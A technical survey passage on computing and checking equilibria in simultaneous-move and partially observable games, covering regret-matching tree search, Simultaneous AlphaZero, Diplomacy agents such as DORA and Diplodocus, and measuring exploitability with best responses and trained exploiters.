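In a discounted zero-sum game, the program learns one value function and improves it repeatedly. It searches $D$ steps ahead from a sample of states and refits the function to the results. By Shapley's argument, an exact search multiplies the largest value error by at most $\gamma^D$. Approximate search and fitting add new errors, so the error $e_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

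$$e_{k+1} \le \gamma^D e_k + \varepsilon_{\text{search}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fit}}.$$

After many rounds it is at most about

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{search}} + \varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}{1-\gamma^D}.$$

If the two new errors add up to 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 1 for a one-step search and 0.24 for a five-step search. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013), first presented in 2002, extended bounds of this kind from single-player problems to zero-sum games. It also reported good learned policies for a small soccer game and a network flow control problem. These results do not carry over to general-sum games, where even exact values may cycle forever.

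Becker and Sunberg extend the discounted bound to errors averaged over a distribution of states, which are closer to what training controls. Their theorem replaces the factor $\gamma^D$ with $\gamma^D C$, where $C$ measures how strongly a sequence of joint actions can concentrate play on states that are rare in training. The error shrinks only if $\gamma^D C$ is below 1.

This condition is very restrictive. The definition of $C$ sums the effects of all sequences of $D$ joint actions. For squared errors and three actions per player, that makes $C$ at least $3^D$, so the theorem applies only if $\gamma$ is below 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it applies only to averages of the 21st or higher power of the errors, which depend almost entirely on the largest errors. The bound on the largest error does not require this condition but is harder to verify for a neural network.

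The theorem also requires a lot of data. If a network takes a million bits to describe and squared errors lie between 0 and 1, keeping the sampling term for the average squared error below 0.01 requires about 3.5 billion states per round, with a separate tree search at each.

### Why tree search needs a no-regret rule at each node

Even a short game tree can be too large to search completely. With two players, three actions per player and five steps, it has 59,049 endpoints. Monte Carlo tree search instead simulates many games from the current state. It adds nodes to the tree as it reaches them and uses the results so far to choose actions at existing nodes.

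In turn-based games and single-player problems, programs often choose the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff, as UCT does. This rule assumes that each action has a fixed average payoff, but when players move simultaneously, the payoff depends on an opponent who is also learning. The rule is also predictable because it doesn't randomise. In matching pennies, an opponent who knew the rule could win every round, although always playing the better of heads or tails would at least have broken even. Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, cite earlier work showing that the most popular optimistic rule fails to converge to a Nash equilibrium even in a one-stage game.

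A no-regret rule such as regret matching avoids this problem at a single node, but a tree with such a rule at every node may not converge to an equilibrium. Kovařík and Lisý prove this by constructing a zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and a no-regret rule for which the average strategies settle outside the set of 1/5-Nash equilibria.

The difficulty is that a node's next result waits until the search visits that node. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 0.3 or enter a subgame whose results alternate between 1 and 0. Entering is worth 0.5 on average. Now let the player repeat the following five rounds:

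| Round | Choice | Payoff | What entering would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | stop | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | stop | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | stop | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | enter | 0 | 0 |

The player earns 0.38 per round. It calculates that always stopping would have earned 0.3 and always entering only 0.2, because it counts the 0 for waiting four times. It therefore has no regret, although always entering would actually earn 0.5.

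Kovařík and Lisý remove this bias by having each node return the average of its results so far instead of the latest one. In the example, entering then appears to be worth about 0.5 in every round, and the player regrets stopping. They prove that search with averaged results converges to an approximate equilibrium if the rule has no regret and keeps trying every action.

In the experiments, search without averaging usually came just as close to equilibrium as search with averaging, and got there faster. Two common rules, regret matching and an exponential-weights rule called Exp3, didn't produce the harmful synchronisation. The averaged version has the stronger guarantee, but it is loose. If the search tries a random action 1% of the time and looks five steps ahead, the formula allows a gain of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after unlimited simulations. The observed errors were typically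 much smaller.

### Simultaneous AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by alternating between tree search and training a network on the search results. Simultaneous AlphaZero extends this method to two-player zero-sum games with simultaneous moves, using averaged search. For each state, its network predicts a value, each player's average strategy and each action's average regret. One simulation runs as follows.

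1. Start at the current state. At each node, both players choose by regret matching, with occasional random actions.
2. At a new node, list the joint actions and the learned values of the states they lead to. Start the regrets and strategies from the network's predictions, scaled down by a weight $w$, and end the simulation with the node's learned value.
3. If the simulation reaches depth $D$ instead, end it with the learned value there.
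4. Move back up the tree. At each node, combine the immediate reward with the discounted value from below, update the payoff matrix and the regrets, and pass up the node's average payoff.

After a fixed number of simulations, the program trains the network to predict the value, strategies and regrets at the root. The program generates further training states by playing against itself.

As described earlier, regret matching can start from the regrets of a similar game. Here the old regrets are only the network's predictions, so they contain errors. Suppose the old solution took $T_1$ rounds of regret matching and the program runs $T_2$ new ones. Let $\delta_u$ be the largest difference between the old and new payoffs, and $\delta_R$ the largest error in the predicted average regrets. The effective number of rounds is $N = wT_1 + T_2$. If the starting regrets aren't too large, Becker and Sunberg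 bound the weighted average regret by

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}} + \frac{wT_1}{N}\,\big(\delta_R + 2\delta_u\big).$$

The old rounds reduce the first term, but prediction errors add the second. With three actions, payoffs in a range of 1, and 64 rounds of each kind, a fresh start gives a bound of 0.217. Giving the old rounds full weight lowers the bound to 0.153 if the predictions are perfect. With regret errors of 0.2, the bound is 0.253, which is worse than with a fresh start. Errors in the predicted strategies further increase the possible gain from deviating.

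### Two tests and their limits

A separate test of the warm start used a pursuit game in which an attacker tries to reach a goal while a defender tries to intercept it. Both steer like cars and can go straight or turn 45° left or right. The solver searched five steps ahead, with 64 old rounds and 64 new ones at each node.

Over 32 paired trials, exact transfer reduced the mean Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone, from 0.251 to 0.150. When the old and new payoffs were the same, transfer helped on average with errors of 0.1 in the regrets and strategies, but hurt on average with errors of 0.2.

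Some of the improvement comes from more computation. If the payoffs are the same and the transfer is exact, the warm-started solver has effectively run 128 rounds instead of 64. At the usual rate of $1/\sqrt T$, doubling the rounds would by itself reduce 0.251 to about 0.18. Warm-starting is useful in practice because the program can do the earlier rounds during training, when there is more time.

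The second test used a game between two satellites in low Earth orbit. One tries to keep the other in view, and its reward is the signal-to-noise ratio of its sensor. The target can hide behind the Earth or in the Earth's shadow. In both games, the programs played each other with 50 simulations per move. The table gives the first program's average advantage, with standard errors, when each program plays both roles equally often.

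| Comparison | Pursuit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values against no learning | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 1.48 ± 0.34 |
| Learned values and warm start against no learning | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 2.78 ± 0.34 |
| Warm start against learned values alone | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.30 |

Most of the benefit in the pursuit game came from the learned values. The warm start added a little, and only with small weights such as 0.025, which makes 64 old rounds count as 1.6 rounds. Larger weights made play worse. Each result comes from a single trained model, so the standard errors don't include differences between training runs.

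The theory assumes that training states come from a fixed distribution, but the program takes them from self-play. The theory also guarantees accurate searches only after enough simulations, and it doesn't specify how many are needed.

The method covers only zero-sum games in which a joint action always leads to the same next state. Kovařík and Lisý note that their results for the search also hold with chance events if there are finitely many states. But with continuous random transitions, nearly every simulation would reach a new state, so the search would rarely revisit a node. Limiting each joint action to a few sampled next states, as SparseGame does, would be a natural remedy, though the tree would grow with the number of samples.

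*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) uses a simpler search that also applies to cooperative games. It builds the complete tree to a fixed depth, evaluates the endpoints with a network, and solves each stage game for a logit equilibrium, the kind of smoothed equilibrium described earlier. The search does not have to choose which nodes to visit, but with two players and three actions each, a tree of depth three already has 729 endpoints.

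### Proposing actions when there are too many to list

All these searches need a list of each player's actions. In the board game Diplomacy, the list is far too long. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Each turn, all players simultaneously give an order to every unit they control. A player can have up to 17 units, with about 26 valid orders each, so one player can have more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other.

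*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced deep Nash value iteration, which trains one network to estimate values and another to propose actions. At each turn of a training game between copies of the agent, the program does the following.

1. For each player, sample 250 actions from the proposal network and keep the 50 it considers most likely.
2. Build the stage game for these candidates, using the value network to evaluate the position after each joint action.
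3. Run 256 rounds of regret matching and take the average strategies $\sigma$.
4. Play according to $\sigma$, but choose a random candidate 10% of the time, and more often in the opening.
5. Train the value network towards
$$r(s) + \gamma\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\hat V(f(s,a)),$$
where $f(s,a)$ is the next position. Train the proposal network to predict $\sigma$.

With two players, the stage game has 2,500 joint actions. The computation is the same as FiniteVI's backup, except that a network replaces the table of values, a short list of actions replaces the full set, and regret matching replaces an exact solver. It looks ahead one step and relies on the value network for everything beyond the next position.

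In two-player zero-sum games, the method converges to the equilibrium values if the program stores values in a table, considers every legal action, visits every state infinitely often and reduces its learning rate suitably. The actual program meets none of these conditions. Its solver also has a weak guarantee. With 50 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the basic regret bound after 256 rounds is 0.44, though the program uses variants of regret matching that usually do better in practice.

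### Finding the actions that are missing

An equilibrium of the game restricted to the short list can be a poor choice in the full game. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors consider only rock and paper. They both play paper, even though scissors would beat it. The proposal network then learns to propose paper even more often, so training can leave scissors out permanently.

To find such omissions, the double oracle method solves the game for the current candidates, finds the best reply among all actions, adds that reply to the list and solves again. In the example, player 1 adds scissors. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays paper with probability 2/3 and scissors otherwise. Player 2's best reply is then scissors, and adding it completes the list. The method works well when an equilibrium needs only a few actions, because finding a best reply takes much less computation than solving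 the full game.

In Diplomacy, the program can't check every possible reply either. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France is strong unless Austria finds one of two actions. A random search would find one about once in a million tries. Their agent DORA (short for "double oracle reinforcement learning for action exploration") therefore starts from a likely action in the current equilibrium, picks a random place on the map and gives new orders to the player's units next to it.

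During training, DORA creates a pool of 1,000 such variations. It tests them against the opponent's eight most likely actions, which takes 8,000 evaluations instead of the 50,000 needed for all 50 candidates. It adds the best variation if the gain exceeds 0.04, and repeats this up to six times. During play, it uses a pool of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.01.

The local changes improve play substantially. In the two-player version of the game, France against Austria, training without a search for missing actions gave a final Elo rating of 927. Adding random actions raised it to 956, and local changes raised it to 1,023. The 96-point lead of local changes over no search corresponds to winning about 63% of the time.

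DORA learned the two-player game without human data, in about a week on 192 graphics processors. It then played 26 games against top human players and scored 78% on average, including 66% as France, the harder side to play. These figures correct for some of DORA's luck. The raw average was 87%, with a win in all 13 games as Austria. To see how the correction works, suppose DORA chooses between two actions with probabilities 60% and 40%, and they are worth 2 and −3 against the opponent's actual move. The average value is 0, so if DORA draws the first action, the correction subtracts 2 from its result.

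Beating strong players doesn't mean the policy is close to an equilibrium, and the next section describes how far trained opponents could exploit DORA.

### Seven players and incompatible equilibria

With seven players and 50 candidate actions each, a stage game has $7.8 \times 10^{11}$ joint actions, so the program estimates its payoffs from samples. Regret matching also no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium. The bigger difficulty arose when agents from different training runs played each other. In a seven-player game, equally strong players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

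| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% ± 1.0% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% ± 0.7% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4% |

SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random seeds, yet each did badly when one copy of it played against six copies of the other. If one run had been stronger, we would expect it to score above 14.3% in those games.

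The likely reason is that players must coordinate without communicating. To attack together, one player must order a move and another must support exactly that move. Suppose two allies could attack either of two regions. A group whose members always attack the same region can be in equilibrium whichever region it is, but a player from a group that attacks one region is no help to an ally from a group that attacks the other. Independent runs of SparseGame fail in the same way when they send one player to the opera and the other to the football.

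Strong results in self-play don't guarantee good results with other players. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may reach different equilibria, though the scores don't prove that either run reached one. An agent that has played only with copies of itself may also misjudge the unfamiliar positions that other players create.

### Anchoring play to human conventions

An agent that plays with people also needs to know their conventions. Starting training from human games helped. An agent that kept its human-trained proposals throughout training scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA.

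Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, went further and penalised departures from human play at every turn. They first trained a network to imitate people, which gives a probability $\tau_i(a)$ for each action. The solver then maximises

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

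where the last term measures how far the player's strategy is from the human one. In each round, it plays action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\log\tau_i(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's average payoff so far and $\kappa$ shrinks as the rounds go on.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80% of the time, but the first pays 0.5 and the second pays 0.6. Once $\kappa$ is negligible, a player with $\lambda = 1$ still chooses the first action 78% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ this falls to 60%, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ the player almost always chooses the second. The human probabilities mainly matter when payoffs are nearly equal, such as when several conventions would work equally well.

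People differ in how closely they follow convention, so the planner draws $\lambda$ at random for each player in every round. The agent then plays with a low $\lambda$. It therefore expects others to behave much like people while it chooses strong replies.

Two agents trained in this way, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. Diplodocus-High scored 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. Diplodocus-Low scored 26% and ranked third. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd.

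The standard error of both Diplodocus scores was four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Anchoring lets the agent follow a convention that its partners already use, but it requires enough human data to imitate. It also doesn't guarantee that the resulting policies are an equilibrium of the original seven-player game.

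### When players don't all see the state

Every method so far assumes that all players know the current state. If they don't, backward induction fails, because what a player should believe about the state depends on how the others have played.

In a simple card game, player 1 sees a card that is strong or weak with equal probability, and can fold and lose 1, or bet. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose 1, or call. After a call, player 1 wins 2 with a strong card and loses 2 with a weak one. Player 2 should call only if the chance of a strong card is below 3/4.

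The chance that player 1 has a strong card after betting depends on how often player 1 bluffs. If player 1 always bets, the chance is 1/2, and player 2 should call. If player 1 bets only with strong cards, it is 1, and player 2 should fold. The last step therefore can't be solved on its own, so the backward method can't start there. In equilibrium, player 1 bets with a third of its weak cards and player 2 calls two-thirds of the time.

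One way to restore the backward method is to plan over decision rules instead of states. Let $b$ be the probability that player 1 bluffs with a weak card. For $b$ below 1/3, player 2 folds and player 1's expected payoff is $b$. For larger $b$, player 2 calls and the expected payoff is $(1-b)/2$. The best choice is $b = 1/3$, which gives the game a value of 1/3. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) develops dynamic programming over sequences of such rules. However, a rule must specify what a player does for everything it might have seen, so larger games have far more rules than states.

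### Sampling histories instead of states

Becker and Sunberg's earlier paper, *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, builds a tree of joint histories, which list every player's actions and observations, so the policies need not be known in advance. Given a joint history, the probabilities of the possible states follow from the rules of the game, whatever policies the players use.

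Each node represents these probabilities by a set of particles, which are sampled states with weights. To extend the tree, the program draws a next state for each particle and gives more weight to states that make the new observations likely. It then groups all nodes that a player cannot tell apart, because that player must act the same way at each.

For zero-sum games, the program solves the tree with counterfactual regret minimisation. This method keeps regrets for each group of histories that a player can't tell apart, and improves both players' policies at all steps together. In the card game, this lets the bluffing and calling probabilities adjust to each other. The version used here takes one player at a time, tries all of that player's actions, and samples the opponent's actions and chance events.

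The error bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states, and the part about the sampled tree also covers general-sum games. The bound requires accurate estimates for every deterministic joint policy, but the paper's formula mistakenly counts joint histories instead. The five-step test described below has about $10^{11}$ joint histories but more than $10^{530}$ joint policies, because each player has six actions and four possible observations, which gives 341 observation histories and $6^{341}$ deterministic policies per player. Correcting the count increases the number of particles needed and makes it grow exponentially with the horizon, but it still doesn't depend on the number of states.

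The test was a game of tag on a continuous plane. The pursuer earns 1 for coming within 0.1 of the evader, and each player sees only which quadrant the other is in. The program searched five steps ahead with 100 particles per node and 1,000 rounds of regret minimisation. It found highly random policies, which make it hard for either player to predict the other. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because its bound on the possible gain is above a billion. The method also becomes impractical with many actions or steps, and it doesn't yet replan during play.

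### Forgetting old observations and learning beliefs

The number of histories grows exponentially with time, so another approach is to have players remember only the most recent steps. With six actions and four observations, a player has about $4 \times 10^{27}$ possible histories after 20 steps, but only 576 possible histories of the last two steps. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) proves that an equilibrium for players with a short memory is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the full game, and that $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as the memory gets longer.

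This holds only if old information loses its value quickly enough. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses a similar condition, which requires the state to mix well over time and the observations to be sufficiently noisy. A card that never changes and that a player sees only once violates it, because a player who forgets the card can't recover that information.

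Neural networks can also learn to summarise a history or predict what is hidden. Ataraxos, the system in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), first learns a policy and values from self-play. It then trains a separate network on the same games to predict the hidden information, which is available in the training records. During play, this network generates likely hidden states for a search that improves the policy. *SkyNet* (2026) instead trains its network to predict outcomes as an additional task, so that the network's internal summary of the history reflects more of what is hidden. It uses no explicit beliefs and leaves the search algorithm unchanged.

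Strong play may not require search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information and very large action sets. They used no human data and rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. Training adjusts the policy directly towards actions that lead to wins, without solving stage games. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings of the public ladder for two-player games. These results show how well it plays against people, but give no upper bound on how much an opponent trained specifically against it could gain.

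## Checking a computed policy: how much could a player gain by deviating?

To measure how close a policy is to an equilibrium, a program fixes the policies of all players but one and computes the best return the remaining player could get. That player's possible gain from deviating is this best return minus its current return. The program repeats this for each player. It doesn't have to find an equilibrium, because a player with fixed opponents faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

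### When the program can list the states

Let $B_i[s,h]$ be the most that player $i$ can expect from state $s$ with $h$ steps left if the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. The program sets $B_i[s,0]=0$ and works backwards:

$$B_i[s,h] = \max_b \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s,h)\Big[r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,B_i[s',h-1]\Big], \qquad a = (b,a_{-i}).$$

Liu and colleagues state this recursion for two-player zero-sum games. Replacing the maximum with an average over the player's own policy gives the player's current return, $V_i^\pi$. From the start state, the player could therefore gain $B_i[s_1,H] - V_i^\pi(s_1)$ by deviating.

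With 1,000 states, 20 steps and two players who have five actions each, computing the best responses takes about 950 million multiplications, the same number that FiniteVI uses to compute its backup matrices. Computing the current returns takes at most another 950 million. The check doesn't require solving any matrix games, so in a general-sum game it can be much faster than computing the policy.

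In the check for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), one player ignores the shared plan while the others follow it. If the plan draws a new joint action at each step, using only the state and the number of steps left, the program replaces $\pi_{-i}$ with the plan's probabilities for the others' actions. The difference can then be negative, because a player who ignores the plan also gives up coordination. For example, if a coin toss sends both players to the opera or both to the football, following it is worth 1.5 to each player and ignoring it is worth at most 1, so the difference is −0.5 and the plan passes the check.

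Plans that link several steps need more care. Suppose a plan for two rounds of rock-paper-scissors picks one action at random and recommends it to both players in both rounds. A player can't gain by deviating if each round is treated separately. But a player who ignores the plan can see the opponent's first action and gain 1 by beating it in the second round. V-learning's plans also link steps through shared random numbers, so the program has to include what a deviating player could infer from earlier play.

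### The mistake of reusing the planning samples

In the earlier example with states $s$, $x$ and $y$, SparseGame drew five next states per joint action. It then had the row player choose its first action with probability 0.4 and the column player with probability 0.2. The table gives the row player's expected payoff, which the column player wants to keep low, under the sampled and the true backup matrix:

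$$\hat Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.633 & 0.567 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.533 & 0.633 \\ 0.633 & 0.533 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Sampled matrix | True matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deviates | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| Row player always plays first action | 0.580 | 0.613 |
| Row player always plays second action | 0.580 | 0.553 |
| Column player always plays first action | 0.580 | 0.593 |
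| Column player always plays second action | 0.580 | 0.573 |

On the sampled matrix, neither player can change their own payoff by deviating, so the policy appears to be an exact equilibrium. On the true matrix, the row player could gain 0.036 by deviating and the column player 0.004. The play in $x$ and $y$ is exact, so these are also the possible gains for the whole game.

If the solver is exact, the gain from deviating is always zero when measured on the planning samples, even with a single draw per joint action, because the solver computes strategies that no player can improve on using those samples. The check is still useful for finding solver errors.

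Sources summarise the two gains differently. The larger gain is 0.036, and Becker and Sunberg would report their sum, 0.040. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide the sum by the number of players, which gives 0.020.

### Why fresh samples can exaggerate the gain

If the program doesn't know the true matrix, it needs new samples for the check. If it uses the same new samples both to pick the best deviation and to measure its payoff, it errs in the opposite direction and tends to overestimate that payoff, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that came out too high. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) uses Jensen's inequality to show that even if each estimate is right on average, their maximum is on average at least as high as the highest true value.

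Suppose both players play the exact equilibrium at $s$, using each action half the time. With five new draws per joint action, one row usually looks slightly better than the other, so the measured gain for the row player averages about 0.012 even though the true gain is zero. With 500 draws, it averages about 0.0012. In a longer game, these errors add up over the steps.

The remedy is to choose the deviation using one part of the new samples and measure its gain using the other. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) credits this method to van Hasselt (2010). The remaining error is downward, as *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) notes, because the deviation chosen from the first part may not be the best. For the 40/60 and 20/80 strategies above, with five draws in the first part, the wrong row is chosen about 5% of the time, and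 the row player's measured gain averages 0.033 instead of 0.036.

Once the program has chosen a deviation, it can estimate the gain by playing complete games, however many states there are. If returns lie between 0 and 10, 10,000 games with the deviation and 10,000 without it estimate the difference with a standard error of at most about 0.07. Correcting for luck can reduce the number of games needed. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games whose payoffs come from simulations, describes a supply-chain game in which each sample took seven hours of processor time. Adjusting the payoffs for the level of consumer demand reduced the amount of simulation needed by up to half.

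If a game is short but has too many states to list, the two biases can be used together to bracket the true gain from deviating. On average, a sampled look-ahead tree for the deviating player overestimates its best return, and playing out the deviation chosen using the tree underestimates it, so both estimates are averaged over many independent trees and games. This tree is smaller than SparseGame's because it branches only on one player's actions and draws the others' from their policies. With five actions, five draws and three steps after the first, it has $25^3 = 15{,}625$ endpoints instead of about 2 million. However, building it requires the opponents' action probabilities at every sampled state, which takes a lot of computation if they also plan by tree search.

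### Bounds from the payoffs already sampled

When new samples would take too much computation, a program can estimate the gain by resampling the old ones. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* illustrates this with a small auction that has 20 simulated payoffs for each pair of strategies. A standard 95% bound allows an error of 5.63 in each average payoff, and so a gain of up to 11.3, in a game where payoffs have a range of 28. The resampling method draws 20 payoffs with replacement from the original 20 for each pair, builds a new matrix and measures the gain in it. Over 50 repetitions, the gain averaged 0.24, and 95% of the results were at most 0.72. The true gain was 0.01, so the resampling estimate was much closer than the bound, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the gain.

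Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, tighten the bound. The usual bound is twice the largest error in any payoff, or 0.067 for the example at $s$. They show that the only errors that matter are underestimating what a deviation would earn against the opponent's strategy and overestimating what the player earns now. At $s$, the sampled matrix underestimates the payoff of the row player's first action by 0.033 and overestimates the player's current payoff by 0.003. The sum, 0.036, is exactly the player's true gain from deviating. In 240 test runs, the new bound was typically 2.3 times the true gain, compared with 11.4 times for the old one.

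That bound requires the true payoffs, so it is mainly useful for diagnosis. For practical use, Lanier and colleagues give a certificate that assumes the highest possible payoff for any deviation the program hasn't simulated, and adds allowances for sampling and solver errors. The program must have simulated every pair of strategies that the players use. To remove all the optimistic assumptions, it must also simulate each player's alternatives against the strategies that the opponent uses. With 21 strategies per player, the total is 80 of the 441 pairs if each player mixes two strategies, but 360 if each mixes 12.

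Each strategy here is a complete policy for defending or attacking a computer network. The certificate covers only deviations to policies on the list, so it doesn't bound what an attacker could gain by training a new policy.

### Trained exploiters

In a large game, nobody can compute the best response exactly, but a learning program, called an exploiter, can search for a good one. The tester fixes the policy, trains the exploiter against it, and measures the exploiter's return in new games. Apart from sampling error, this gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might gain more.

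Timbers and colleagues tested how close the bound comes to the true gain in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, where they could calculate that gain. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, neural-network exploiters found between 86% and 97% of the possible gain. In a much larger poker game, an exploiter found 99% of the gain against a player who acted at random, but only 69% against one who always called. An older method with a hand-made poker formula found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always called. Neither method did better against both players, so a tester should try more than one.

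An exploiter can also fail because it never wins during training and so has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues believe this happened in chess, where their exploiter beat an AlphaZero-style agent after the agent's first 50,000 training updates but not after 100,000 or more. In Go, however, their exploiter learned to beat a strong agent by steering the game towards final positions that the agent misjudged. Under the computer's scoring rules, stones that human players would have removed as dead still counted.

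Exact calculation of the best response, where possible, is preferable to training an exploiter. In Leduc poker, the exact best response took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds.

### How exploitable DORA was

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two exploiters against DORA, their agent that had beaten top human players at two-player Diplomacy. One exploiter used an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together, and treated DORA as part of the environment. The other started from DORA's networks and continued the same value iteration, but ran regret matching only for itself while DORA's strategy stayed fixed.

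| Exploiter | Win rate against DORA | With DORA searching for extra actions during play |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 77.0% | not tested |
| Adapted value iteration | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| Adapted value iteration, learning values only | 65.7% | 60.5% |

The standard errors are all below one percentage point. If the exploiter played both sides equally often, a 90.5% win rate means that the two players' possible gains add up to at least 0.81 out of a maximum of 1, counting a win as 1. DORA was therefore far from an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that exploiting a fixed agent is easier than being hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't have to balance its own probabilities.

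DORA's regret matching uses random sampling, so its strategy varies between runs. The tests also had the exploiter plan against the average strategy from three runs, then play against the strategy from a fourth. The exploiter could therefore take advantage of patterns common across runs, but not of random errors specific to the run it played against.

The fall from 90.5% to 85.8% suggests that searching for extra actions made DORA harder to exploit. It doesn't prove this, because both numbers are lower bounds, and the second exploiter may have fallen further short of a best response.

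### Recent tests in large games

Several recent papers also use trained exploiters. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly in two small poker games, and in larger games trains a new exploiter for 10,000 updates at each checkpoint. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent for Liar's Poker with a separate exploiter for each position in the bidding order, because a weakness may appear in only one position. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters by different methods to replace one agent in a large population, and reports the best exploiter's gain.

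*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, an exploiter eventually won more than half its matches against every policy tested. This shows that none of them was an exact equilibrium. Each policy's distance from equilibrium depends on the exploiter's win rate against it.

Upper bounds are much rarer. Nash-VI computes one while it learns, but it has to store a table of all states. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) derives upper bounds for policies that imitate experts in discounted games. These bounds depend on how much a player's best response can change when the other players' policies change slightly, so a small imitation error doesn't guarantee low exploitability in every game.

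### What matches between agents can reveal

Head-to-head matches show which of two agents wins more, but they can miss serious weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. Timbers and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc poker. A nearly unexploitable program won 0.72 per game from a learned agent, while a best response would have won about 2.39.

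For the same reason, the matches between versions of Simultaneous AlphaZero don't show how exploitable the best version was.

Matches between separately trained agents can show whether their policies are compatible, and they also test one particular deviation. In seven-player Diplomacy, a copy of DORA from one training run scored far less than an equal share against six copies from another. So if all seven players use one run's policy, a player who switches to the other run's policy would score less. A score above an equal share would have shown that the six copies' policy was not an equilibrium. The low scores don't rule out other profitable deviations.

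When separate runs can select different equilibria, the test must use the combination of policies that the players will follow. If one run selects the opera and another selects the football, each run's policies pass the test, but the combination fails if each player follows a different run.

### Finding the cause of a possible gain

A test that considers only the actions on the planner's list can miss profitable deviations. In the Diplomacy position described earlier, the agent overrated France's chances until its list included one of Austria's two strong replies. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) gives a small zero-sum game in which players are restricted to a shortened list of actions. The equilibrium of this restricted game leaves more to gain by deviating in the full game than any other pair of actions on the list. The deviating player should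 therefore be allowed to use every legal action and to plan until the real end of the game.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No gain on the planning samples, but a gain on fresh ones | Too few samples | Plan again with four times as many draws; the gain should roughly halve |
| A gain even on the planning samples | Solver not converged | Run the solver longer, or solve a few stage games exactly |
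| Good results with copies from the same run, poor results with other runs | Mismatched equilibria | Give all players the same run and compare |
| No gain within the planned steps, but a gain over the whole game | Horizon cut too short | Plan further ahead and measure the gain to the last step again |
| An exploiter wins with actions the planner never considered | Missing actions | Add those actions, solve again and train a new exploiter |
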